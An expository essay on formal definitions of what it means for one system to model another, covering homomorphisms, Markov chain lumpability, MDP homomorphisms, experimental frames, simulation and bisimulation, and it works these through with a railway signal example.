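# What it means, formally, for one system to be a model of another

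## Systems, states and the question of what counts as a model

Engineers, biologists and philosophers often say that a thermostat, a brain or, more recently, a trained neural network contains a model of another system. Loosely, this means that something in the first system corresponds to the second and helps the first deal with it. Control theorists, mathematicians and philosophers have tried to make the claim exact enough to be true or false, but their definitions differ on whether a given system contains a model.

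Suppose a signal light across a railway yard changes between red and green on a fixed schedule, and passing wagons often block the view of it. On the near side is a box with a camera and a small lamp. The lamp shows the signal's colour at every step, even when a wagon is in the way. An inspector who opens the box might find a notched wheel that turns one notch at each step, and the camera corrects the wheel's position whenever the signal comes into view. She might instead find a paper strip on which someone wrote out the colours in advance, or a cable that runs under the tracks to the switch behind the signal, with the camera connected to nothing. The lamp behaves the same way in all three cases. Most people would probably call the wheel a model of the signal, hesitate over the strip and reject the cable, but it is not obvious what rule they would be applying, or whether that rule would still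 work for a brain.

### States, updates and coupling

In the formal work on this question, a system is a set of states and a rule, called the update, that gives the next state from the present one. A state includes everything about the system at a given time that affects what it does next, at the chosen level of detail. Time advances in discrete steps. Some systems also take an input that affects the next state, and many produce an output that other systems can register. The target is the system to be modeled.

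Let the signal in the yard have four phases, 0, 1, 2 and 3. It advances one phase at each step and returns from 3 to 0. It shows red in phases 0 and 1 and green in phases 2 and 3. Its set of states is {0, 1, 2, 3}, its output is the colour, and it takes no input. A person who sees red once cannot tell whether the phase is 0 or 1, and so cannot tell whether the next step will bring red or green. A second look one step later identifies the phase, since red after red occurs only in phase 1 and green after red only in phase 2. The four states do not include other facts about the signal, such as the temperature of the bulb and the age of the paint. Leaving them out is a choice, and much of what follows about models depends on such choices.

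An agent and its environment are two systems whose outputs serve as each other's inputs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give a simple description of this coupling in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The agent has a set of states X, a readout *r* that turns its current state into an action, and an update *u* that gives its next state from its current state and a sensor value. The environment has a set of states Y and a function *e* that takes its current state and the agent's action and returns its next state and a sensor value.

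1. The agent, in state *x*, takes the action *a* = *r*(*x*).
2. The environment, in state *y*, receives *a*, moves to *y′* and sends out the sensor value *s*, where (*y′*, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *a*).
3. The agent receives *s* and moves to *u*(*x*, *s*).

The pair (*x*, *y*) now updates without outside input, according to *h*(*x*, *y*) = (*u*(*x*, *s*), *y′*). For example, a thermostat may have the states "on" and "off" and control a room that warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The sensor value is "cold" if the new temperature is below 20 degrees and "warm" otherwise, and the thermostat switches on at "cold" and off at "warm". From (off, 20), the pair moves to (on, 19), then back to (off, 20), and repeats this cycle forever.

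Two coupled systems form one larger system, and someone has to decide where to draw the line between them. Virgo and colleagues give the agent and the environment slightly different mathematical forms (a Moore machine and a Mealy machine), but they say this is for convenience and that neither form is inherently agent-like. Their definitions are also deterministic, so describing the yard in their terms requires including the wagons' movements in the environment's state. The signal is then only part of the environment, and the box may be a model of the signal and of nothing else in the yard. The coupling in the yard also runs one way, since the signal keeps its schedule whatever the lamp shows.

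### How to read a commuting diagram

Several of the definitions compare two ways of getting from the same start to the same finish. Mathematicians draw the comparison as a square:

```
 target now  ---- update of the target ---->  target next
     |                                             |
    map                                           map
     |                                             |
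     v                                             v
 model now   ---- update of the model  ---->  model next
```

Each arrow is a function. One route from the top left corner to the bottom right applies the target's update and then maps the result into the model. The other maps the target's state into the model first and then applies the model's update. The diagram commutes if both routes always end in the same state, that is, if *m*(*t*(*y*)) = *v*(*m*(*y*)) for every state *y* of the target, where *m* is the map, *t* is the target's update and *v* is the model's update.

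Suppose the target is a clock that counts the hours from 0 to 23, and its model is a twelve-hour dial. The map takes each hour to its place on the dial, so 17 goes to 5. If the clock advances first, 17 becomes 18, which maps to 6. If the map is applied first, 17 becomes 5, and the dial then advances to 6. The two routes agree at every hour. If the dial sticks at 11, however, the routes disagree at only two hours, 11 and 23, but the diagram no longer commutes, because the condition in its strict form requires agreement at all 24.

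A map that makes this square commute is a homomorphism, the central notion in the definition of a model as a structure-preserving map. Other definitions keep the square but change what is at its corners or the direction of the map. In one version that Virgo and colleagues describe, the bottom row holds the agent's states and the top row holds probability distributions over some hidden fact, which change by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The map runs upward, from each state of the agent to the distribution that an observer attributes to it.

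### Being a model and having one

The word "model" has four meanings in these discussions, and arguments about thermostats and brains easily slide from one to another.

A system can be a model in the sense that it behaves like its target. The neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses the well-known case of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A belt from the engine spins a pair of metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise and close the throttle valve, which reduces the flow of steam and slows the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder and others have used the governor as an example of control without representation. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), Seth agrees that it contains no explicit predictive model but allows that it can be described as an implicit one, because the distance of the balls from the central column maps onto variables that affect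 the engine's output. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) extends the idea to whole organisms: an organism becomes a model of its surroundings as their regularities shape its body, both over its lifetime and over evolutionary time.

A system can also have a model, which means that it holds states about the target, such as an estimate of the signal's current phase. Virgo and colleagues take the contrast between being and having a model from Seth and Tsakiris (2018), *Being a beast machine*, an article on the bodily basis of selfhood, and understand "having" to mean that the system's states encode priors, the probabilities it starts from before the next piece of evidence. In his earlier article, Seth makes a similar contrast and suggests when it matters. He argues that an implicit model like the governor is enough when there is a simple correspondence between disturbances and the right responses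 to them. Explicit inference is useful when the same sensory state can have several causes and the same cause can produce several sensory states. The signal in the yard meets both conditions, since red can come from phase 0 or phase 1, and phase 0 can produce either a red image or a picture of a wagon.

The distinction between being a model and having one is not sharp. Virgo and colleagues interpret one of their earlier results as showing that being a model implies having one, at least when a controller can observe all of its target. They also concede that their own theory, in which an observer assigns the beliefs, might count as "being" a model in Seth and Tsakiris's terms, though they continue to use "having".

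The model can also belong entirely to an outside observer. An engineer who writes down equations for the governor has a model of it, but this doesn't imply that the governor has a model of anything. The free energy principle is a theory on which organisms persist by keeping the long-run surprise of their sensory states low. *Living models or life modelled?* (2020) argues that writers on the principle confuse the models that scientists use as instruments with the models that organisms supposedly use to get about. If the scientists' models were taken as real features of organisms, there would be so many models that the notion would become trivial. Virgo and colleagues accept much of this criticism but not its conclusion. They hold that a model is part of a stance an observer may take, but that the patterns in a system's dynamics that make the stance possible are real properties of the system.

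Logicians also use "model" for a structure in which every sentence of a given set is true. The integers with addition, for example, are a model of the group axioms. This sense relates a structure to a set of sentences, and it has no bearing on whether the box in the yard models the signal.

### Craik and Ashby

The idea that an organism might carry a working model of its surroundings owes much to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head of external reality and its own possible actions could try out alternatives before acting. Craik had real machines in mind, such as Lord Kelvin's tidal predictor, which imitates the tides with gears. To use it, a person translates the state of the sea into gear positions, lets the gears turn, and translates the new positions back into a tide. On Craik's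 definition, the machine is a model because it has "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", and he insisted that he meant nothing obscure or non-physical by this.

The first two stages follow one route around the square above. Translating back is harder if the map has discarded detail. With the clocks, for example, a 6 on the small dial could mean six in the morning or six in the evening. Craik's proposal also joins two senses that Seth and Tsakiris later separated, being a model and having one. The tidal predictor is a model of the tides, and a harbour master has a model because he owns the predictor. An organism would have its model in the same way, by containing a part that behaves like the world outside.

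*The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis in the philosophy of mind, finds in Craik the ideas that models work through structural similarity to their targets, that their main function is prediction, and that the brain's job is regulation. Structural similarity, prediction and regulation need not occur together. The paper strip in the yard, for example, predicts well but shares little structure with the signal's mechanism.

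W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, was mainly interested in regulation. His textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats machines as sets of discrete states that change step by step, and most of the definitions still use this setting. The book also contains his law of requisite variety, which, as Seth states it, requires a successful controller to be able to enter at least as many states as the system it controls. This limits how simple a controller can be, but a system can have many states, as a lottery drum does, without controlling anything. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant went further and argued that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, a claim that has long been disputed.

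### Present uses of "world model"

Machine learning researchers now also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment (its structure, its state or the way it changes) that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Because the representation must be learned, this definition would exclude the notched wheel if a watchmaker cut it by hand, however well it kept step.

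*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus either and proposes a narrower definition, in which a world model is a compression of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. Whether a device compresses its target depends on how one describes the target. A wheel with four notches compresses the physical signal, with its wiring and paint, but compresses nothing if the target is only the cycle of four phases. The paper also distinguishes world models for understanding, which should expose the hidden state of a situation, from those for prediction, which should produce plausible futures, and it ranks understanding first. A video generator can produce convincing futures and still lose track of hidden facts that matter for control. *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for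 Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from Conant and Ashby, and treats a world model as a compressed global representation that could result from good regulation.

A different ambiguity is which system is being modelled. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue that one should ask what an internal state is a state of before asking what it represents. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a model of the joint process predicts the stream of actions and observations that the coupled pair actually produces. In each case, they build the smallest adequate model by treating two histories as the same state exactly when both lead to the same predictions.

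In their example, the choice determines whether a model needs finitely or infinitely many states. The environment is a single hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, the other holds it fixed, and the agent gets a noisy reading at every step. A model of this environment has to handle any sequence of actions, including holds of any length. Repeated readings of the same bit can push the odds on its value ever closer to certainty, so the model needs infinitely many states. If the environment is coupled to a controller that never holds the bit more than twice before tossing again, only finitely many of those odds ever arise, and a finite model predicts everything the pair will do. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from such interaction may encode the joint process and leave out how the environment would respond to other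 actions. A researcher who found this representation inside a trained network could easily mistake it for a model of the environment.

Five precise definitions can help sort out these uses. Under the first, a system is a model of a target if some map from the target's states to its own commutes with the dynamics of the two systems. The second is more permissive and replaces the map with a simulation relation, a pairing of states under which one system can match every step the other takes. Under the third, a system has a model if an observer can assign to its states beliefs about the target that change consistently as the system acts and receives signals. The fourth considers only behaviour, so an agent has a model if someone could reconstruct how its environment works from the choices it makes across many tasks. The fifth requires that the agent have internal states from which one can decode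 features of the target, and that it use them.

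## A model as a structure-preserving map

A street map is useful because tracing a route on it mirrors driving through the town. A driver who has to take the middle road at a three-way junction and then turn left can check the map at each junction, or work out the whole route on paper and then drive it without looking. If the map is good, she ends up in the same place either way. *Morphisms (Should Be) Everywhere* (Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann, 2024) uses this case to argue that all understanding and explanation depend on finding compatible operations in two domains. A correspondence alone is not enough. Someone could pair every street with a differently coloured pin, but she could not plan a route with the pins, because nothing one does with them corresponds to driving.

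Logarithms work in the same way. To multiply 100 by 1,000, one can look up their logarithms, 2 and 3, add them, and find the number whose logarithm is 5. Before there were calculators, people used printed tables of logarithms to replace multiplication with addition. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann also discuss an old chess puzzle in which two black knights stand in the top corners of a three-by-three board and two white knights in the bottom corners, and the player has to make the colours change places. Most people struggle to do this in their heads. But if one joins every pair of squares that are a knight's move apart, the eight outer squares form a ring. The knights cannot pass each other on the ring, so each must go halfway round, which takes four moves, or sixteen for all the knights together. The ring omits the layout of the board but preserves which squares a knight can move between.

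These examples are the best argument for defining a model as a structure-preserving map, because in each one a person can work in the easier system and know that the result holds in the harder one. The definition states exactly what must be true of the two systems for this to be possible. It does not refer to materials, purposes or minds. Given two systems and a proposed map, anyone can check whether the map qualifies.

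### The condition and its direction

For systems without inputs, a homomorphism is a map *h* that makes the square commute:

*h*(update(*x*)) = update′(*h*(*x*))

for every state *x* of the target, with the prime marking the model's update. In the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Model* (1993), Joslyn and Turchin give the same equation a physical reading. The target is a world that changes according to its laws, the model is a set of representations that changes according to rules, and the map is a measurement, a perception or an observation.

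The equation covers one step, but it implies agreement over any number of steps. After two steps, for example, *h*(update(update(*x*))) equals update′(*h*(update(*x*))), which equals update′(update′(*h*(*x*))). Someone who has checked that the equation holds for every state can therefore run the model any number of steps ahead without checking again.

The map runs from the target onto the model. Each target state goes to exactly one model state, but several may go to the same one, so the model can lose detail. On the twelve-hour dial, for example, 5 and 17 share a position. A map in the other direction would have to choose a single hour for each position, and no such choice commutes, because twelve ticks return the dial to its starting position but move the clock into the other half of the day. The target states that share a model state form a block, so finding a homomorphism amounts to finding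 a coarse-graining in which the current block alone determines the next.

If the map never merges two states, it is an isomorphism, and the systems differ only in their labels. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a mechanical device, an electrical circuit and a differential equation that, with suitable constants, all relate input to output in the same way. An engineer who wants to know how a heavy machine will behave can build the circuit or solve the equation instead, and one who needs to solve the equation can build the circuit and read off the answer. Ashby notes that none of the three has priority, since any can stand in for the others.

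Most useful models are not isomorphic to their targets. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann point to Gauss's proof that a map can preserve all the distances on a surface only if the two have the same curvature at every corresponding point. No flat map of the earth can do this, but people can still find their way with one because it preserves the junctions. Ashby gives a more practical reason from biology. Someone who watches a bird build its nest ignores the detailed activity of the neurons in its brain, and Ashby asks when such "half-truths" are scientifically respectable. He answers that partial knowledge can be complete in itself. The rules for multiplying even and odd numbers, such as odd times odd is odd, cover only a tiny part of arithmetic, but they settle every question that can be put in terms of even and odd. Knowing that 2 × 4 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16 is also partial knowledge, but it does not give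 4 × 8.

### Which details one can drop

The signal in the railway yard shows that some groupings work and others do not.

| Phase | Next phase | Parity, now and next | Colour, now and next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | even, odd | red, red |
| 1 | 2 | odd, even | red, green |
| 2 | 3 | even, odd | green, green |
| 3 | 0 | odd, even | green, red |

Grouping the phases by parity gives a two-state blinker. Odd and even phases always alternate, so the diagram commutes. Grouping by colour fails because phase 0 is followed by another red phase and phase 1 by a green one, so no single next state for "red" is correct for both. Of the fifteen ways to group the four phases, only three make the diagram commute: keeping them all separate, grouping them by parity, and merging them all into one.

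The blinker preserves the dynamics but not the colours, since each of its two states covers one red phase and one green one. The colour changes only after an odd phase, so a person who knows the parity knows whether a change is coming but not which colour is showing. If the model must also yield the colour, it has to keep all four phases apart, so it can be no simpler than the signal itself. A claim that a map preserves structure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which structure.

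The colour grouping fails in a common way. Ashby describes an experimenter who records only the angle of a pendulum and finds that the same angle has different successors at different times, depending on which way the pendulum is swinging. Once she also records the angular velocity, each state has a single successor. Ashby concludes that a "system", for scientific purposes, is a list of variables and not the object itself, and that much of an experimenter's work is changing the list until it gives definite predictions. Adding parity to colour solves the problem in the same way, because the two together identify the phase.

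Any machine has at least one workable simplification, and many have several. Ashby arranges them in a lattice, a diagram that shows which simplifications can be obtained from others by merging more states. The machine with every state distinguished is at the top, and a machine with a single state that follows itself forever is at the bottom. His definition of a model is looser than the one based on a one-way map. Two systems are models of each other if some simplification of one is isomorphic to some simplification of the other. A tin mouse can model a living one in this sense if one ignores both the tin and the protein. The model is better the higher the shared simplification is in both lattices.

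The paper strip in the yard is a model of the signal under Ashby's definition but not under the stricter one. The strip has a position for every step its author wrote out, far more than four. No map from the signal's phases to the strip's positions commutes, because after four steps the signal is back where it began and the strip is not. But grouping every fourth position on the strip together gives a cycle isomorphic to the signal, at least until the strip ends.

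A more worrying consequence of Ashby's definition is that any two systems are models of each other to some degree, because every lattice has the same one-state machine at the bottom. Ashby seems to have had this in mind when he asked readers, as an exercise, "To what degree is the Rock of Gibraltar a model of the brain?" The rock and the brain both persist, which is all that a one-state model captures. His ranking by height in the lattice deals with this case, but it leaves open whether much richer mappings are also easy to find.

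### Models of chance processes

If the target behaves randomly, its next state is not determined, but the probability of each possible next state may be. Ashby gives the example of a roulette wheel, where the colour of the next throw is unpredictable but the probability of red is constant. In a Markov chain, which is a system of this kind, the present state determines these probabilities and the earlier history makes no difference.

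Suppose a pump is either working (A) or has one of two faults (B or C), and that it changes from step to step with these probabilities:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A manager who cares only whether the pump works can merge B and C into "broken". From either fault, the pump returns to working with probability 0.2 and stays broken with probability 0.8. From A, it stays working with probability 0.6 and breaks with probability 0.4. These four probabilities define a two-state chain. The two faults turn into each other at different rates, but this doesn't affect the two-state chain because it treats them as one state.

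*Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976) gives the general condition, called lumpability. For every pair of blocks, all states in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second. The commuting square still applies, with probabilities in place of single states. Letting the pump change and then grouping the outcomes gives the same probabilities as grouping first and then letting the small chain change.

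If the last row is changed so that C returns to A with probability 0.4 and stays at C with probability 0.5, the condition fails, because the chance of repair is 0.2 from B and 0.4 from C. To predict a repair, the manager would now need to know how long the pump has been broken. A pump that has just broken has fault B three times out of four, so its chance of repair at the next step is 0.25. If it is still broken after that step, fault C has become more likely, and the chance of repair rises to about 0.29.

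Some chains fail this test but still yield a smaller Markov chain, though only when they start from certain probabilities. Peng (1996) discusses this property, called weak lumpability. For these chains, whether the small chain is a correct model of the large one depends on the starting probabilities. The existing conditions are also hard to check when the chain is large, which is when a smaller model would be most useful, so *An Eigenvector Condition for Markov Chain Lumpability* offers a different test.

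### Inputs, and parts of a larger system

A thermostat or a brain also takes inputs, and the map has to translate these as well as the states. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, give a definition that covers this. Let the target have states *X* and inputs *I*, and let the model have states *M* and inputs *J*. A map between them consists of a function *μ*ₛ from *X* to *M* and a function *μ*ᵢ that takes a state and an input of the target and returns an input of the model. They must satisfy

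*μ*ₛ(update(*x*, *i*)) = update′(*μ*ₛ(*x*), *μ*ᵢ(*x*, *i*))

for every state *x* and input *i*. The map is a model if it is also surjective in two respects:

- Every state of the model corresponds to at least one state of the target.
- Whatever state the target is in, every input of the model is the translation of some input of the target.

Without inputs, this reduces to a homomorphism from the target onto the model.

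The input function may depend on the target's state. Suppose a shunting engine runs on a circular track and its driver has a lever marked "forward" and "back". A dial that models the engine's position has two buttons, "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". Which button corresponds to "forward" depends on which way the engine faces, so no fixed mapping from lever positions to buttons is correct for engines facing either way.

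Baltieri and colleagues need this freedom mainly to relate a whole system to its parts. A thermostat and its room together have no input, but the thermostat alone receives a sensor value at each step. A map from the pair to the thermostat drops the room's temperature but must still supply that sensor value. Since the pair has no input to translate, the value has to come from its state. At (off, 20), the room is about to cool to 19, so the map supplies "cold", and at (on, 19) it supplies "warm". If the value could not depend on the state, it would be the same at every step, and the thermostat in the diagram would never switch back and forth as the real one does.

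This makes a map from the whole to the part possible, but the thermostat is still not a model of the whole. The map is not surjective on inputs, because in any one state the pair yields only one sensor value, while the thermostat can accept two. Baltieri and colleagues point out that, on their definition, any model of a system without inputs must also have no inputs. This restriction matters for the internal model principle, a family of results about what controllers must contain.

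The cable in the railway yard shows why some such restriction is sensible, even if it may seem harsh to exclude the thermostat. The cable holds whatever colour it last received. If the input function feeds it the signal's next colour at every step, the diagram commutes, even though grouping the phases by colour had failed, but only because the input function supplies the right colour each time. Surjectivity excludes the cable because a signal in a given phase can send only one next colour. The notched wheel, considered without its camera, meets the condition because it turns without input.

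A part that runs without input can be a model of the whole, but sometimes an uninteresting one. Treat the signal and an unconnected clock in the yard office as a single system, and forget the clock. The signal then satisfies the definition as a model of the pair. Baltieri and colleagues call such a model trivial. The target's states are pairs (*m*, *f*), its inputs are pairs (*j*, *h*), and its update splits into two separate updates:

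update((*m*, *f*), (*j*, *h*)) = (update_M(*m*, *j*), update_F(*f*, *h*)).

The map that keeps *m* and drops *f* is a product projection. It commutes, but the model is trivial because *m* and *f* are not coupled, so *m* gives no information about *f*. A projection between coupled parts can be informative. The parity blinker is not trivial in this way. Two independent two-state blinkers would repeat after at most two steps, but the signal takes four, so one cannot split it into parity and an unrelated remainder.

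### Actions and rewards

A Markov decision process combines inputs with chance. In each state an agent chooses an action, and the state and the action together fix the probability of each next state and the expected reward. Such processes quickly grow too large to solve. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, shrink them by extending an earlier method of Dean and Givan so that it also exploits symmetry. Their homomorphism has a function *f* from the states of the large process onto those of the small one and, for each state *s*, a function *gₛ* that translates the actions available there. It must satisfy two equations, in which *P* and *R* are the probabilities and rewards of the large process and *P*′ and *R*′ are those of the small one:

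- *P*′(*f*(*s*), *gₛ*(*a*), *f*(*s*′)) = the sum of *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*″) over all states *s*″ in the same block as *s*′.
- *R*′(*f*(*s*), *gₛ*(*a*)) = *R*(*s*, *a*).

The equation for *P*′ is the lumpability condition, applied to each action after translation.

Suppose a robot on a ten-by-ten grid earns a reward for reaching the north-east corner. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through that corner, so every cell below the diagonal has a mirror image above it, and going east from one is equivalent to going north from the other. Merging each cell with its mirror image, and translating the actions to match, shrinks the grid from 100 states to 55. The merger would be impossible with the same translation of actions in every cell, because going east from both a cell and its mirror image leads to cells that are not mirror images.

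An optimal policy for the small process yields an optimal policy for the large one. If the policy for the small process is to go east from a merged cell, the robot goes east from the lower cell and north from the upper one. This is probably the clearest example of what the structural definition offers, because the model has a specific use and the result is guaranteed.

Rewards play the same role here as the colours did for the signal. If someone puts a charging point in one cell and rewards the robot for visiting it, the robot's movements are as symmetric as before, but the merger no longer preserves the rewards. The pattern painted on the floor can differ in every cell without affecting the merger. Merging states that agree in their rewards and in where their actions lead is closely related to bisimulation, which compares systems by matching their steps. Both equations require exact agreement,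 so a small error in one estimated probability can separate two states that belong together. This is one reason researchers have developed approximate versions.

### Validity relative to a set of questions

Engineers who build simulations have a general framework for saying what a model must preserve, which *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts* (Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim, 2000) dates to a 1976 textbook. Its central notion is the experimental frame, a specification of the conditions under which people observe a system or experiment with it. *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) treats validity as a relation between a model, a system and such a frame, so a claim that a model is valid is incomplete unless it names the frame.

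Their example is a forest fire. A crew fighting one needs to enter the present fuel, wind and terrain and get a detailed map of where the fire will be in, say, five hours. A planner who wants to keep fires from reaching a housing estate needs to cover a wider area at lower resolution, simulate many possible patterns of lightning and weather, and compare different layouts of fire breaks. The output can be as simple as whether the estate burned. A model good enough for the planner may be useless to the crew.

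Zeigler and Sarjoughian distinguish three strengths of validity within a frame. A model is replicatively valid if its behaviour agrees with the system's, within a tolerance, in every experiment the frame allows. Predictive validity also requires being able to set the model to a state that corresponds to the system's and predict behaviour not yet observed. Structural validity requires the model to imitate, step by step and component by component, how the system makes its transitions. The wheel, the strip and the cable are all replicatively valid in a frame that records only the lamp's colour. The cable can't be used to predict anything, because it shows no colour until the signal sends one. The strip can be used to predict colours only as far ahead as its author wrote them. The wheel also goes through the same cycle of transitions as the signal, though by different physical means.

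The parity blinker is a perfect model in a frame concerned only with whether the colour will change at the next step, but it is no use in a frame concerned with which colour is showing. Zeigler and Sarjoughian observe that it is easier to find a valid model for a more restrictive frame. They also warn that even a very detailed model can be badly wrong if its components work differently from the real ones.

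That last point causes trouble when the model is supposed to be inside an organism or a machine. In a simulation project, the frame comes from the project's objectives, which its sponsors can state. No one has written down a frame for a brain. A biologist who claims that a brain models some part of the world can make the claim true by choosing a narrow enough set of questions, so she also has to explain why those are the right questions for that brain.

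## A model as a system that matches behaviour step by step

Suppose two boxes in the railway yard each contain a notched wheel that turns one notch at every step. One wheel has eight notches and the other has twelve. The colours on both follow the signal's order (red, red, green, green, then red again), so two lamps that start at the same point in that order always agree. But there is no homomorphism between the wheels in either direction. After eight steps the smaller wheel is back at its starting notch and the larger one is not, so a map from the smaller to the larger would have to send one notch to two different notches. A map from the larger to the smaller fails for the same reason after twelve steps.

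The wheels do correspond, but we need a relation to describe how. A relation can give a state several partners or none, whereas a function gives each state exactly one. If we number the notches on each wheel from 0, we can pair a notch on one wheel with a notch on the other whenever their numbers leave the same remainder when divided by four. Each notch on the smaller wheel then has three partners, and each notch on the larger has two. Paired notches have the same colour, and wheels at paired notches are again at paired notches one step later, so an observer who sees only the lamps can never tell the boxes apart.

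### Milner's unwritten programs

The British computer scientist Robin Milner used such relations to compare computer programs. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) transcribes the opening of a handwritten 1970 memo in which he says that programmers commonly store data in an awkward form to save time or memory, but still think about it in its natural form. In his example, a program replaces every occurrence of one character in a text with a second text, so replacing each "o" in "foo" with "bar" gives "fbarbar". The program works on arrays of characters, while the programmer has in mind a simpler, unwritten program that works on strings. Milner wanted to make the correspondence between the two explicit. Once the real program is proved to simulate the ideal one, a proof that the ideal program is correct also applies to the real one.

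Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, treats two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other. This equivalence ignores how a program controls the order of its steps and how it represents its data, leaving roughly the algorithm. *where simulation came from* quotes a history of the subject by Davide Sangiorgi, a former student of Milner's, who thinks the most important contribution was perhaps the proof method, which is to list all the pairs of related states and check each pair by looking one step ahead.

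### Matching every step

The general definition allows a state to have several possible successors. *Bisimulation as a Logical Relation* (2020) defines a transition system as a set of states with a function that gives, for each state, the set of states it can reach in one step. In the labelled version, there is one such function for each action. Let A and B be two systems of this kind whose states also have outputs. A relation between their states is a simulation relation if every pair (*a*, *b*) in it meets two conditions:

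- *a* and *b* have the same output.
- For every step that A can take from *a* to some *a′*, B can take a step with the same action from *b* to some *b′*, and the pair (*a′*, *b′*) is also in the relation.

B simulates A if some simulation relation gives every starting state of A a partner among the starting states of B.

Suppose a machine has two states, red and green, and can either stay or switch at each step. We pair phases 0 and 1 of the signal with the machine's red state, and phases 2 and 3 with its green state. When the signal goes from 0 to 1, the machine can stay at red, and when the signal goes from 1 to 2, the machine can switch to green. The other two steps work in the same way, so the machine simulates the signal. This pairing is the same grouping by colour that failed as a homomorphism because no single successor of "red" was correct. It works here because the machine's red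 state has two successors.

The signal does not simulate the machine, because the machine can show red three times in a row. If the signal starts in phase 0, it can match the second red by moving to phase 1, but it turns green on the next step. If it starts in phase 1, it turns green one step sooner.

A machine that simulates a system in this way is a safe over-approximation of it, so whatever is impossible in the machine is also impossible in the system. The two-state machine can produce every sequence of red and green, so it rules out only a third colour. A four-state machine can rule out more if it keeps track of how long the present colour has lasted, may switch after one step and must switch after two. It too simulates the signal, and it cannot show red three times in a row, so an engineer who has checked this for the machine knows that it holds for the signal. But the machine can show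 red for a single step, which the signal, once running, never does, so an engineer who checked the machine for that fault would get a false alarm.

If one system simulates another, it can also produce every sequence of actions that the other can. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025), a text on the theory of programming languages, points out that the converse may fail. Suppose that in one design, pulling a lever leaves a signaller free to send the next train left or right. In a second design, the pull opens one of the two routes, and the signaller cannot control which. Both designs allow the same two sequences, "pull, left" and "pull, right". But the second design cannot simulate the first, because it has no state after the pull from which both routes are open. A list of possible sequences omits this difference, which matters for planning.

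### Matching in both directions

A bisimulation is a simulation relation that is still a simulation relation when one swaps the two systems. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them. According to *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018), the first full definition appeared in two papers of 1981 by David Park. One of these, Park's *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, applies it to finite automata, machines with finitely many states that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. (Park uses "simulates" in the opposite direction from most later writers, so that the second system matches the steps of the first.)

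The eight-notch wheel is bisimilar to the signal. Phase 0 is paired with notches 0 and 4, phase 1 with notches 1 and 5, and so on. From any pair, each system has only one possible step, and the two steps lead to another pair. The paper strip, which failed the one-way test for a homomorphism, is not bisimilar to the signal. The signal can match every step along the strip, but the strip's last position has no successor, so the strip cannot match the signal's next step. An endless strip would be bisimilar to the signal.

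Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Suppose one lever always unlocks the points, after which the signaller can throw them, and another lever sometimes unlocks them and sometimes jams. The second lever can do everything the first can. The first can also match everything the second can do, because a jammed lever takes no further steps that need matching. The two levers are therefore equivalent in Milner's sense, but they are not bisimilar. A bisimulation would have to pair the jammed state with the first lever's unlocked state, from which the signaller can throw the points, and the jammed lever cannot match that step.

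For deterministic systems, a homomorphism that preserves outputs is a special case of bisimulation. Suppose *h* makes the square commute and *h*(*x*) always has the same output as *x*, and pair each *x* with *h*(*x*). The target's only step leads from *x* to update(*x*). The model's only step leads from *h*(*x*) to update′(*h*(*x*)), which equals *h*(update(*x*)) because the square commutes. The two new states are therefore also paired, and since neither system has another possible step, the match holds in both directions. The parity blinker fails only because it does not preserve the colours.

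Park also proved that two deterministic automata accept the same strings if and only if a bisimulation relates them, so for these machines, matching in overall behaviour is equivalent to matching step by step. The lever example shows that this equivalence can fail when a state has several successors for one action.

### Refining a partition

A procedure called partition refinement finds all the bisimilar states in a finite system. It starts by putting states with the same output into one block. It then splits every block whose members can move into different blocks, and repeats this until nothing changes. On the signal it runs as follows:

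1. The colours give the blocks {0, 1} and {2, 3}.
2. Phase 0 moves to 1, which is in the red block, but phase 1 moves to 2, which is in the green block, so {0, 1} splits. Phase 2 moves to 3, in the green block, but phase 3 moves to 0, in the red block, so {2, 3} splits as well.
3. Every block now contains a single phase, and the procedure ends with four states.

No two phases of the signal are bisimilar, so no smaller deterministic machine can reproduce its colours from every phase. On the eight-notch wheel, grouping the notches by colour gives {0, 1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6, 7}, and the first round splits these into {0, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 6} and {3, 7}. Notches 0 and 4 both move into {1, 5}, and each of the other pairs also moves into a single block, so the procedure stops. The four blocks form an exact copy of the signal.

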